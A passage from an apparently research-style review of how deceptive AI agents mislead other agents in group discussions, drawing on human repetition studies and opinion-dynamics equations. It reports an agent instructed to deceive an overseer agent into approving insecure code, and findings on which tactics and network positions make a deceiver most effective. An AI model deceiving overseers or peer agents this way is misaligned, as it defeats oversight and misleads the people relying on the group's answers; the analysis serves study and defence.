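Experiments on persuasion between agents can have a similar problem. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent asked an overseer agent to approve something the overseer had grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. Across three settings, instructing the first agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points. In those runs, the agent could keep arguing after a rejection, sending up to four messages in total, while the comparison runs stopped at the overseer's first decision. The 31-point increase therefore combines the effect of lying with the effect of having more chances to persuade.

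Smith and colleagues found a larger increase, 36 points, when they kept only the deceptive runs in which the agent attempted deception and followed its other instructions, and compared them with runs without any attempt. This comparison is not randomised. The experimenters chose which agents received the instruction, but each agent's behaviour determined whether its run counted, so the two sets of runs may differ in ways other than the deception.

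### Whether honest agents convert each other

If honest agents spread the decoy among themselves, the deceiver becomes less necessary as the discussion goes on. Huang and colleagues looked for such spread in the groups with three deceivers. For each honest agent that did not yet hold the decoy, they counted how many of its six honest peers did. The agent's chance of switching to the decoy in the next round was 9% when no peers held it and 66% when five or more did. In every model, the chance rose with each additional peer holding the decoy, up to four.

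Huang and colleagues conclude that the deceivers start spreading the decoy and honest agents then pass it on. This social reinforcement may well happen, but the count is of peers that had switched in private, and the agent can't see those switches. Those peers could influence it only through their messages, most of which did not endorse the decoy.

The same pattern could appear even if the honest agents did not influence each other. They are copies of one model and have read the same messages, so if those messages have already persuaded five of them, the sixth is probably close to switching too. The model's memory of the true answer is also weaker for some questions than for others. On those questions many agents will switch, so each of them will have many converted peers.

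The first round shows how much this sorting could matter. Nearly every agent enters it without a converted peer, yet in every model at least 23% of the honest agents end it with the decoy as their answer. The average chance with no converted peers is as low as 9%, so the chance in later rounds must be much lower still. Those later cases come from discussions where nobody has switched yet, which are likely to be the ones where the question or the model makes agents hardest to sway.

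A cleaner test would be to pick one point in a discussion, replace the converted peers' messages with neutral ones, leave the deceivers' messages unchanged, and ask the private question again. The saved transcripts should be enough for this, since Huang and colleagues can rebuild the exact prompt for any private question.

An agent's own public message is also linked to whether it switches to the false answer. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that privately held the true answer at the start of a round and then saw the false claim during that round. By the end of the round, 2.3% of the agents that publicly corrected the claim had switched to the decoy, compared with 39.7% of those that endorsed the claim. The rates for agents that hedged or kept silent were in between.

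Some of these agents had probably changed their minds before they spoke. Among those that endorsed the decoy, 45.5% held it after the round if all three deceivers had spoken before them, compared with 24.0% if none had. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the first speaker in each round, so that any private switch had to come after the public message. The gap remained. Of these first speakers, 1.8% switched after a correction and 27.8% after an endorsement.

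This establishes only the order of events. Huang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would require a controlled intervention. An agent that is already wavering is more likely both to concede in public and to switch afterwards. Another possible explanation is that the deceivers' script tells them to reinforce any agent that accepts even part of their position. An agent that concedes first in a round may read up to three messages of encouragement before the next private question. If this encouragement causes the switch, a concession is dangerous mainly while a deceiver is still in the discussion to exploit it.

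### Adding deceivers, and adding honest agents

The first deceiver raised the share of decoy answers by 44 points, and the next two together added only 16. Three deceivers send three times as many messages as one, but they also look like three separate agents who agree, and they replace two more honest agents who could oppose them. Because all of this changes at once, the smaller increase may not be another sign that repetition has diminishing returns.

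Each added deceiver can do more damage than the one before. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) reports tests of a layered system in which three models pass their answers to a final model that combines them. The system's answers won 60.2% of comparisons when none of the three models was deceptive, 54.1% when one was, 46.9% when two were and 31.2% when all three were. The third deceiver lowered the win rate by more than twice as much as either of the first two, probably because it left the final model with no honest answer to work from.

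*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* reports a similar threshold, according to an online summary of the paper. In its setup, one agent collects opinions from five peers before deciding. The agent's accuracy falls with each peer that argues for a wrong answer, and collapses once three or more do. A single deceiver may be more powerful in the chatroom because it can address the whole group 16 times and because honest agents can then repeat its claim to each other.

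Groups of different sizes can have the same share of deceivers but different numbers of them, such as one among three agents and five among fifteen. *How Does Adversarial Influence Scale in Multi-Agent Systems?* (Wu, Cekinmez and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Huang and colleagues, relates the damage to both the number and the share. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) gives earlier evidence that the share alone does not determine the damage. With a third of the agents running on the model under attack, the attack spread more effectively in a group of 15 than in a group of 3. However, the attack was a string of text added to the prompt to make the model misbehave, so a false claim might not spread in the same way.

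Huang and colleagues tested whether adding honest agents protects a discussion by reducing the deceiver's share of the group. They compared honest agents left alone with one deceiver to honest agents in groups of ten discussing the same questions. After 16 rounds, 45.6% of the lone agents and 39.3% of the honest agents in groups of ten gave the decoy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

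The average combines large effects in opposite directions. GPT-OSS agents gave the decoy 83.3% of the time when alone with the deceiver and 45.9% in a group, so having peers protected them. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite agents gave it 46.7% of the time alone and 70.7% in a group. These results come from only ten questions per model and dataset, and little can be inferred from two group sizes about the sizes in between. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that the behaviour of language model groups changes nonlinearly as they grow.

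Other studies also give little reason to rely on larger groups. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Multiagent Collaboration Attack* that a persuasive adversary could lower the accuracy of a group debate. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that one such adversary lowered accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help. Letting models retrieve documents or choose the best of several drafts could make the problem worse by making flawed arguments more credible. Kraidia and colleagues' adversary argues strategically. Huang and colleagues' deceivers used a simpler approach, following a short script that tells them to be confident and concise and forbids them to invent sources, and still misled nearly half of the honest agents.

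The deceiver argues its claim in all 16 rounds whether the group has two agents or ten, so only its share of the messages changes, from a half to a tenth. Comparing the two groups therefore shows whether messages from other agents weaken the claim's effect, but not how often a deceiver needs to speak. To measure the effect of repetition, an experimenter would have to keep the group the same and let the deceiver speak once in some discussions and several times in others.

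## Repetition and persistence in people and in single models

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that vary how often people hear a claim, and researchers have recently run similar tests on single language models. Nobody in these experiments answers objections or encourages waverers, so the tests come closer than a group discussion to measuring what a deceiver gains from repetition alone. Experiments on people also give some idea of how long a false belief lasts once its source has gone.

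### Why repeated claims seem truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students 60 plausible claims that few would have known to be true or false, such as that the thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body (quoted in Bernstein, 2005). The students judged whether each claim was true and how sure they felt. They did this in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some claims appeared in every session. Ratings of the repeated claims rose, whether the claims were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

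The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person processes information. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Other things that make a statement easy to process have the same effect. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) cites experiments in which people accepted a statement more readily if it rhymed or was printed in a colour that was easy to read.

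Fluency may not fully explain why repetition makes statements seem true. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* reports that telling people a statement has been repeated, without repeating it, affects how true they judge it to be. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, found that retrieving a statement from memory can also make it seem truer. A person might therefore come to believe a false claim more strongly by recalling it after the speaker has left.

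The first test on a language model produced a result similar to the one in people. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, had 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3 rate 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance. The participants then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. GPT-3's second prompt listed the earlier statements and ratings. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, previous exposure raised the truth rating by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not rise in either.

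Griffin and colleagues found that repetition did not raise truth ratings, in people or in GPT-3, when participants had also rated the statement's truth the first time. Hasher and colleagues did find a rise under those conditions, but their students had two weeks to forget their earlier answers, whereas Griffin and colleagues' participants finished in about ten minutes. An agent that has already committed to an answer may therefore be less swayed by repetition, at least while that answer remains in its prompt. If so, Yan and colleagues' agents had some protection, since their prompts included their previous private judgements.

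Newer models don't all follow the human pattern. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, asked four models to act as social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the repeated claim and three claims it had not seen. The feeds stayed in its prompt throughout. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings across 100 statements and four kinds of rating.

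The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated claims than unseen ones. The estimates come from a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences between statements and between feeds.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
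| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

(GPT-5-nano's figures for truth and importance are not statistically different from zero.)

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, a tendency to rate familiar things more highly in every respect. The distinction between the two models is less clear than this, because Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by more than 0.6 points. In a simpler regression from the same study, a claim in the middle of Gemma's scale rose about as much in importance (by 0.82 to 0.88 points) as in truth (by 0.87 to 0.92).

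It hardly matters to a deceiver which label is right, because an agent that finds a false claim more important as well as truer is no less misled. The differences in the size of the truth effect matter more. Repetition raised truth ratings by a full point in Qwen, slightly less in Gemma, a tenth of a point in Llama and not at all in GPT-5-nano.

All four models are small, so these results may not hold for stronger ones. The experiment compares five exposures with none, so the first exposure might have produced the whole rise, in which case a deceiver would gain nothing by repeating itself. The models' own reactions may also have contributed, because a model that reshared a post or commented on it favourably could see that reaction when it rated the claim.

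### What each further repetition adds

In people, the first few repetitions of a statement increase belief in it the most. Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. According to their abstract, as quoted in Guts and Growth's *Repetition of Misleading Information*, truth ratings kept rising, but along a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, going from 1 showing to 3 adds as much as going from 9 to 27.

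In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four language models one or more news reports, varying the number, and asked whether a claim was true or false. The 80 false claims were about invented people, so the models had no knowledge to check them against. The reports were identical except that each came from a different invented outlet. The table shows how often the models answered "true".

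| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so repetition could add almost nothing. Llama and phi4 rarely accepted a claim after one report but usually did after three. Gemini Pro accepted more claims with three copies of a report than with one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

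Forcing Gemini Pro to choose between "true" and "false" hid much of the effect of repetition. When Metales and colleagues also let it answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies. The extra option made little difference to phi4, whose acceptance rose from 33% to 96%, a slightly smaller increase than under the forced choice.

Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, a drop that the human curve does not show. The longer prompt does not explain phi4's drop, because phi4 still accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Llama's acceptance fell to 40% in that test, so length may explain its drop. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that reached the length limit before giving a verdict, but without those cases its acceptance after ten copies was still only 61%. A long run of identical text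 may make some models less likely to accept a claim.

However, deceivers in group discussions rarely repeat themselves word for word, and rewording can change how often a model accepts a false claim. Gemini Pro accepted every false claim when three outlets reported it in different words, but only 76% when the outlets used identical text. Llama accepted 34% of the reworded claims and 71% of the copied ones.

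Repetition had much less effect on claims that contradicted something the models knew. With three copies of a report, phi4 accepted 24% of these claims, Gemini Flash 31% and Gemini Pro 16%, up from 6% or 7% with no report. In Huang and colleagues' chatroom, three deceivers led GPT-OSS agents to abandon most of the facts they had known. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a deceiver's arguments, or the agreement it wins from others, may mislead models more than repetition alone.

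### One voice repeated, or several voices

Each additional copy in that experiment also came from a new outlet. When a deceiver repeats its claim, the number of sources grows only if honest agents take up the claim. In a study of people, Weaver and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of this kind of social reinforcement.

In one of their experiments, 177 students read comments from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners on whether the state should preserve open space. Some students read one comment in favour. Others read three, either all from a man called Jim or one each from Jim, Mark and John. The students then estimated how strongly the group favoured the idea, from 1 to 7, and what share of homeowners in the state supported it:

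| Comments read | Estimated support in the group | Estimated support in the state |
|---|---|---|
| One, from one person | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three, from one person | 5.43 | 66% |
| Three, from three people | 6.22 | 72% |

Jim's two extra comments therefore raised the estimate of the group's opinion by 0.77 points, about half the 1.56-point rise that three different people produced. Most students knew that only one person had spoken, and the result held when Weaver and colleagues analysed those students alone. Repetition also raised estimates in another experiment, in which the extra comments were exact copies that looked like an e-mail glitch. People who read the copies put support for the opinion at 44%, compared with 38% among those who read the comment once.

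Weaver and colleagues report that one person repeating an opinion had, on average, 90% of the influence of three people. That figure compares the ratings themselves, not the increases over a single comment. By the same measure, a single comment from Jim in the open-space experiment already had 75% of the influence of three people (4.66 against 6.22). The increases varied a great deal. In an experiment about choosing a chief executive for the music company Napster, the repeated opinion raised the estimate of the group's view by 1.90 points, and three separate people raised it by 1.45.

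These results concern what people think the group believes, which may differ from their own views. Weaver and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty (1981), in which students who read three arguments from one fellow student were no more persuaded than students who read only one. Still, a deceiver could benefit from making its claim look popular, since people often treat a popular view as more likely to be right.

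People who knew where a group stood were also less affected by repetition, at least briefly. Repetition did not change students' estimates of Republican support for a moderate position on abortion, but it raised their estimates for an invented Belgian party from 43% to 63%. In another experiment, Princeton students knew that the idea of adding professional schools was unpopular on campus, and at first they disregarded one student's repeated calls for them. But after five minutes on an unrelated article, students who had read the repeated calls estimated campus support to be higher than those who had read a single call. Weaver and colleagues suggest that the opinion still felt familiar but the students had become less aware of why.

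A language model whose prompt contains the full discussion can reread who said what, so it has no obvious equivalent of this forgetting. A summary that keeps the claim but drops the speaker's name could have a similar effect, but that is only a hypothesis.

For language models, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, provide the closest comparison to Jim against Jim, Mark and John. They gave 13 models two tables about a fictional person, organisation or other subject. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. When a government agency supplied one table and a social media user the other, most models favoured the government's. The researchers then added support for the social media version in three ways and measured how far the models' answers moved towards it:

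| Support for the social media version | Average shift, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together above one copy | 6.2 |

Showing the table twice reversed every model's preference for the government, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user without repeating the table barely changed their answers. The models' answers thus depended much more on how often the information appeared than on how many sources supported it. Telling the models to disregard simple repetition reduced its effect but usually did not restore their original preference.

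Metales and colleagues got a different result when they attributed all three copies of a report to one outlet. Llama then accepted none of the false claims, compared with 71% when the copies came from three outlets. The figures for phi4 were 62% and 90%, so both the repetition and the additional outlets had an effect. Gemini Pro accepted 61% with one outlet and 76% with three, but neither figure differed significantly from the 64% it accepted after a single report.

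Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, although Metales and colleagues used a compressed version, so a difference between models is a less likely explanation for the contrast. The difference in tasks probably explains much of it. Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two equally plausible answers, so a slight influence could decide the outcome. Metales and colleagues presented no rival answer, and the model could simply reject the claim. A discussion in which a deceiver and an honest witness give conflicting accounts seems closer to the task Schuster and colleagues used.

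Different outlets sometimes share a source, and the models differed widely in how they handled that. When a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims, true or false. The note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. In a discussion like the one about the turnip, some models might therefore count each agent that repeats Hannah's claim as another witness, even if she is the only source named in the record.

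A persistent deceiver would most naturally repeat a claim several times in its own name but in different words, and neither study tests this. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites three studies in which debate amplified errors through repetition, but several agents speak in a debate, so one agent's repetition is hard to separate from the others' agreement.

### Sticking to one story

Repetition can also make a speaker look consistent. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) had two actors join four ordinary participants to name the colours of a series of blue slides. When the actors called every slide green, the participants said green 8.4% of the time. When the actors called two thirds of the slides green and the rest blue, the figure fell to 1.3%, close to the 0.3% in groups without actors.

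The actors who wavered said "green" two thirds as often as the consistent ones but had less than a sixth of the influence. The number of false statements can't easily explain this difference, so the participants seem to have responded to the actors' consistency. A deceiver that stays in a discussion can show the same consistency, but it also has more chances to contradict itself than one that leaves after a single statement, which has no chance to do either.

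That language models respond to consistency in this way is a hypothesis. Yan and colleagues forbade their deceiver to switch stories, and Huang and colleagues' deceivers defended one answer throughout, so neither experiment includes a deceiver that wavers. The nearest result, on honest minorities, comes from a study cited in *Who Convinced Whom?*, in which a single correct dissenter sharply reduced how often models yielded to others. That study shows that having a dissenter helps, but not whether the dissenter's consistency matters.

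### After the source has gone

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) removed the deceivers from groups of people. Participants watched a stationary light that seemed to move in the dark and said aloud how far it had moved. Each group began with actors who gave exaggerated estimates. The experimenters replaced the actors with new participants one at a time, then replaced the earliest ordinary participants too, until nobody in the group had ever heard an actor.

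*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes groups of two to four members at a time, of whom one to three were actors at the start. For comparison, some people made estimates alone or in groups without actors. In every condition that began with actors, the estimates fell sharply towards the natural level, but the exaggeration outlasted the actors by several rounds of replacement because newcomers learned it from people who had learned it from the actors.

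The honest participants therefore kept the false norm going for a time after the actors who started it had left. A group of agents might be slower to recover, because Jacobs and Campbell also replaced the people whom the actors had misled, whereas an operator who removes only the deceiver leaves every misled agent in place. Their participants could also look at the light for themselves. Agents discussing a factual question can similarly draw on the model's own knowledge, but Yan and colleagues' agents could not go back and see where the turnip went.

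There is no close counterpart for language models. Yan and colleagues' exit experiment removes the deceiver but keeps the same honest agents for three rounds. Yan and colleagues' observers resembled newcomers in that they joined with no evidence of their own, and they rarely adopted either testimony. Fresh agents might therefore help reduce the influence of a false claim, but the observers did not replace anyone, and an agent that never commits to an answer cannot correct the group.

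A correction can also fail to undo a false claim. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the messages gave them another cause.

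A language model can recover much more completely if the false claim is removed from its prompt. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examined 115 cases in which a model had adopted a false claim. The experimenters rebuilt the original request from the stored version, with the same instructions and settings, and sent it again. Of the 115 new answers, 108 were correct. The request was the same as before, so the result mainly confirms that adopting the claim left no lasting trace in the model.

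True evidence helped the model far less when a false claim came with it. In another test on the same 115 cases, the experimenters gave the model a false claim together with verified evidence that contradicted it, and only 24 of the answers were fully correct. This resembles Johnson and Seifert's finding that accurate information did not cancel a false statement in people's minds. The test does not directly replicate theirs, because the model received the falsehood and the evidence together, whereas their readers received the correction afterwards.

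An operator can delete text from an agent's prompt, which Johnson and Seifert could not do with their readers' memories. In a group, however, deleting the deceiver's messages would not restore the original request if other agents had already repeated the claim.

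## Mathematical models of a speaker who never changes its mind

An equation for how beliefs change can be used to calculate how removing the deceiver at any round would affect what the rest of the group later believes. Researchers developed such equations for human groups decades ago, and in 2026 several teams fitted them to language models.

### Belief averaging

In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, a person's belief in a claim is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In every round, each person replaces that number with a weighted average of their own belief and other people's. If everyone listens to everyone else, at least indirectly, they normally end up with the same belief.

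The result is different if one person never moves. Everybody else gives that person at least a little weight, so each round brings their beliefs closer to the fixed one, and eventually they share it. A low weight only slows this down. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, point out that the stubborn person needs neither competence nor a good reputation to bring the others around.

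Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a second pull in 1990. In their model, people also stay tied to the belief they started with. Abedini and colleagues write the update as follows, with g and a here standing for their Greek letters:

b_i(t+1) = g s_i + (1 − g) a b_i(t) + (1 − g)(1 − a) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

- b_i(t) is agent i's belief after round t.
- s_i is its initial belief, the one it stays tied to.
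- g is the strength of that tie, from 0 (none) to 1 (the agent never moves).
- a is the weight that the agent gives to its current belief, as against other agents' beliefs, in whatever share g leaves over. It also runs from 0 to 1.
- w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. These weights add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted mean of the others' beliefs.

When g is 0, the first term disappears and the rule is DeGroot's.

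### Three groups with the same deceiver

Suppose four honest agents discuss a claim with one deceiver, whose belief in the falsehood is fixed at 1. Every agent weights the others equally, and a is 0.2. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

The honest agents start with the same belief and hear the same things, so they always agree with each other. If their belief is b, the mean of the other four beliefs each of them hears is 0.75b + 0.25.

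| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one (g = 0, honest start 0): deceiver stays | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Case one: leaves after round one | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Case two (g = 0.3, initial belief 0): deceiver stays | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Case two: leaves after round one | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Case three (g = 0.3, initial belief 0.6): deceiver stays | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
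| Case three: leaves before round one | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In case one, the honest agents are not anchored to their initial beliefs. Their new belief is 0.2b + 0.8(0.75b + 0.25), or 0.8b + 0.2, so each round moves them a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. If the deceiver leaves after round one, the four remaining agents all have a belief of 0.20, so averaging among themselves no longer changes it.

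In the second case, the agents are also pulled toward the truth. Each round, their belief in the false claim, b, becomes 0.56b + 0.14. It settles at about 0.32, where the deceiver's pull and the truth's pull balance. After the deceiver leaves, only the pull toward the truth remains, and b shrinks by 30% each round.

In case three, the deceiver makes its false statement before the discussion starts, and the agents absorb it so fully that they are now tied to a belief of 0.6. This tie keeps them at 0.60 even if the deceiver leaves at once. If the deceiver keeps talking forever, it moves them only another 0.13.

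Exit matters little in case three because the first statement has changed the belief that the agents return to. A strong first impression alone would not have this effect. If the statement raised the agents' current belief to 0.6 but they remained tied to 0, with g at 0.3, their belief would fall to 0.42, 0.29 and 0.21 in the three rounds after the deceiver left.

In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the false testimony did most of its damage whether the deceiver then stayed or left. Of the three cases, only case three resembles this. In case two, the group should have recovered after the deceiver left. Case one is harder to rule out because votes don't show how strongly an agent holds a belief. After three rounds, its honest agents' belief in the false answer is 0.49 if the deceiver stayed and 0.20 if it left, so an agent that votes for the likelier answer would vote for the truth either way.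 But the real groups mostly failed to reach the truth, so case one doesn't fit either.

The testimony could plausibly have reset the agents' starting point in that experiment. Before they read any testimony, more than three quarters of their private votes were "unknown", so they had hardly any view to return to. A group discussing something that its members already know should be closer to case two, and removing the deceiver should help it more.

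The model still matches only the shape of the results, because the 0.6 is arbitrary. Another version would look almost the same over three rounds. If the first statement lifts belief to 0.6 and g is 0, the agents also stay at 0.60 after the deceiver leaves. If the deceiver stays, they reach 0.80 after three rounds, compared with 0.70 in case three. The difference becomes large only later, as belief approaches 1 in this version and levels off at 0.73 in case three. The early plateau in Huang and colleagues' 16-round discussions is evidence for some tie, since a deceiver that never stops should eventually convert everybody if there is none. But the plateau can't show whether the agents were tied to the truth or to something the deceivers had already changed, because belief levels off in both case two and case three.

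### How well the equations fit real agents

Abedini and colleagues tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on six language models. Their agents answered multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing a software tool. Each agent first answered alone, then exchanged messages for ten rounds, reporting in each how probable it found each option. The researchers instructed one agent to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer throughout and to rebut the others. The agents never saw the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, which the researchers fitted afterwards to the reported probabilities.

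The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 when a model reproduces the data exactly and 0 when it does no better than the data's average. The Friedkin-Johnsen model had an R² between 0.85 and 0.98 when fitted to all the rounds, depending on the language model and the questions. Abedini and colleagues also fitted it to the rounds up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, where its R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. On both tests, the fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest of the six language models.

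These scores are high, but they rate forecasts of the level of belief. According to the paper, discussions like these usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so many beliefs will have stopped changing by round 8. A forecast of no change after round 7 should therefore also score well.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, avoid this problem by scoring how well a model predicts the change from one round to the next. Three agents, none of them deceptive, diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their answers over five rounds. Each agent read the previous answer of just one neighbour. On the runs used for fitting, the Friedkin-Johnsen model's R² was only 0.30 to 0.37. Pokharel and Dantu also fitted each model to two runs of a case and predicted a third:

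| Language model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

(A negative score means that the predictions were worse than the average change.)

These figures don't contradict the higher ones, because predicting changes is harder than predicting levels, and predicting a new run is harder than continuing an existing one. A deceiver that pushes in one direction for ten rounds also produces a regular drift, which is easier to predict than the small movements of three honest agents. But on new runs, adding a tie to the starting belief did not improve predictions over plain averaging. That tie is the only difference between cases one and two, so the evidence for it is weaker than Abedini and colleagues' scores suggest.

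The last column shows Pokharel and Dantu's own model, in which each agent is tied to a hidden belief, or anchor, that may differ from its first answer. They introduced it because averaging can never take a group outside the range of its starting beliefs. Yet in one Llama run, the agents began with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. At least one agent exceeded the starting range for the correct diagnosis by more than 0.10 in 77% of Llama's runs, 23% of Qwen's and 27% of gpt-oss's.

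Pokharel and Dantu say that their positive result comes from Llama alone and that they inferred the anchor from the agents' answers rather than finding it inside the model. The agents sent each other short explanations, so they may have given each other new reasons. Two doctors who both lean towards COVID on different grounds can each become surer after comparing notes, even though averaging two estimates of 0.60 would leave them at 0.60.

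Whatever its cause, this behaviour matters when a deceiver leaves the group. While the deceiver is present, the range already extends to 1, so the limit rules nothing out. After it leaves, the equation limits each honest agent's belief to that of the most convinced remaining agent or to its own starting belief, whichever is higher. Real agents might exceed this limit by talking each other further into a falsehood that the deceiver only made plausible. This is only a possibility, because the beliefs that Pokharel and Dantu saw leave the range were in a correct answer, with no false claim in play.

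### Stubbornness, position and the size of the group

The model predicts that more stubborn honest agents resist a deceiver better. In case two, raising g from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the resting belief from 0.32 to 0.12. Abedini and colleagues tried to produce the same effect with prompts and measured the attack success rate. They used only questions the group got right without an attacker, and counted the honest agents that went from the correct answer to a wrong one.

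Prompts for more stubbornness and persuasiveness generally lowered that rate, and telling the honest agents to be more persuasive helped most consistently. In the equation, that instruction is closer to changing the weights they give each other than to changing g. Ministral's agents remained highly vulnerable under every prompt.

Stubbornness may not protect agents much if the deceiver speaks first. In case three, raising g to 0.6 lowers the resting belief only from 0.73 to 0.65, and the belief still settles at 0.60 if the deceiver leaves early. Stubborn agents are less swayed by later statements, but they are equally slow to give up what they took from the deceiver's first one.

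A deceiver's position in the network had a larger effect. In a star network, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which hear from nobody else. With six agents, the average attack success rates were as follows:

| Deceiver's position | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.65 |
| Any position, when every agent hears every other | 0.33 |
| Edge of a star | 0.24 |

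The equation predicts this order. An agent at the edge of a star gives all its outside weight to the centre. If the deceiver in case two were at the centre, its weight would rise from a quarter to 1, and the honest agents' resting belief would roughly double. Many real systems are stars, with one agent assigning and collecting the work. Removing a deceiver from the centre also disconnects the other agents, so they can't correct or mislead one another until someone replaces it.

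The model predicts the effect of group size less well. With equal weights and the other settings of case two, one honest agent with the deceiver would settle at 0.65, while nine would settle at 0.17, because each of the nine gives the deceiver only a ninth of its outside weight. Abedini and colleagues found some of this dilution when they increased the group from four agents to eight, though less when the deceiver was at the centre. But in Huang and colleagues' chatroom, adding honest agents lowered the share giving the decoy by only 6.3 percentage points, from 45.6% to 39.3%.

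The equation can reproduce those two figures if the weights are unequal. With the shares taken as average beliefs and the initial belief set to 0, each of the nine honest agents would have to give the deceiver about 77% of its outside weight, although the deceiver writes only a tenth of the messages. They may have listened to it that much because it was the only participant with a firm position. Or honest agents may have repeated the decoy, in which case some of the weight attributed to the deceiver belongs to them. The average also combines models that moved in opposite directions, so a single set of weights would fit none of them well.

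The parameters g and a are also not fixed properties of a language model. In one of Abedini and colleagues' settings, a highly stubborn and persuasive attacker misled GPT-OSS-120B agents only 9% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' groups of ten, a single deceiver got nearly half of the honest agents on the same model to give the decoy answer. An agent has far more basis for judging answers to a common-sense question with listed options than to a question about an obscure painter's birthplace, so values fitted to one task may be a poor guide to another.

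### When a claim can spread without its source

Averaging models treat belief as a matter of degree. Contagion models track how many agents have adopted a claim and how many others each of them persuades on average. This average is called the reproduction number, a term from epidemiology.

Suppose that a deceiver persuades one agent and leaves. If each adopter persuades half an agent on average, the later waves contain 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 agents, and about two agents in all ever adopt the claim. If each persuades 1.5 agents, the waves grow to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, and the claim keeps spreading without the deceiver. In a small group, adopters soon run out of new agents to persuade, so the average number each one persuades falls during the discussion.

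If the reproduction number is below one, the claim stops spreading, but agents that have already adopted it may not give it up. Patients usually recover from an infection, whereas an agent may hold a decoy until the final vote. In a group of five, a deceiver that persuades three agents before leaving can therefore produce a majority for the decoy, even if those three never persuade the fourth.

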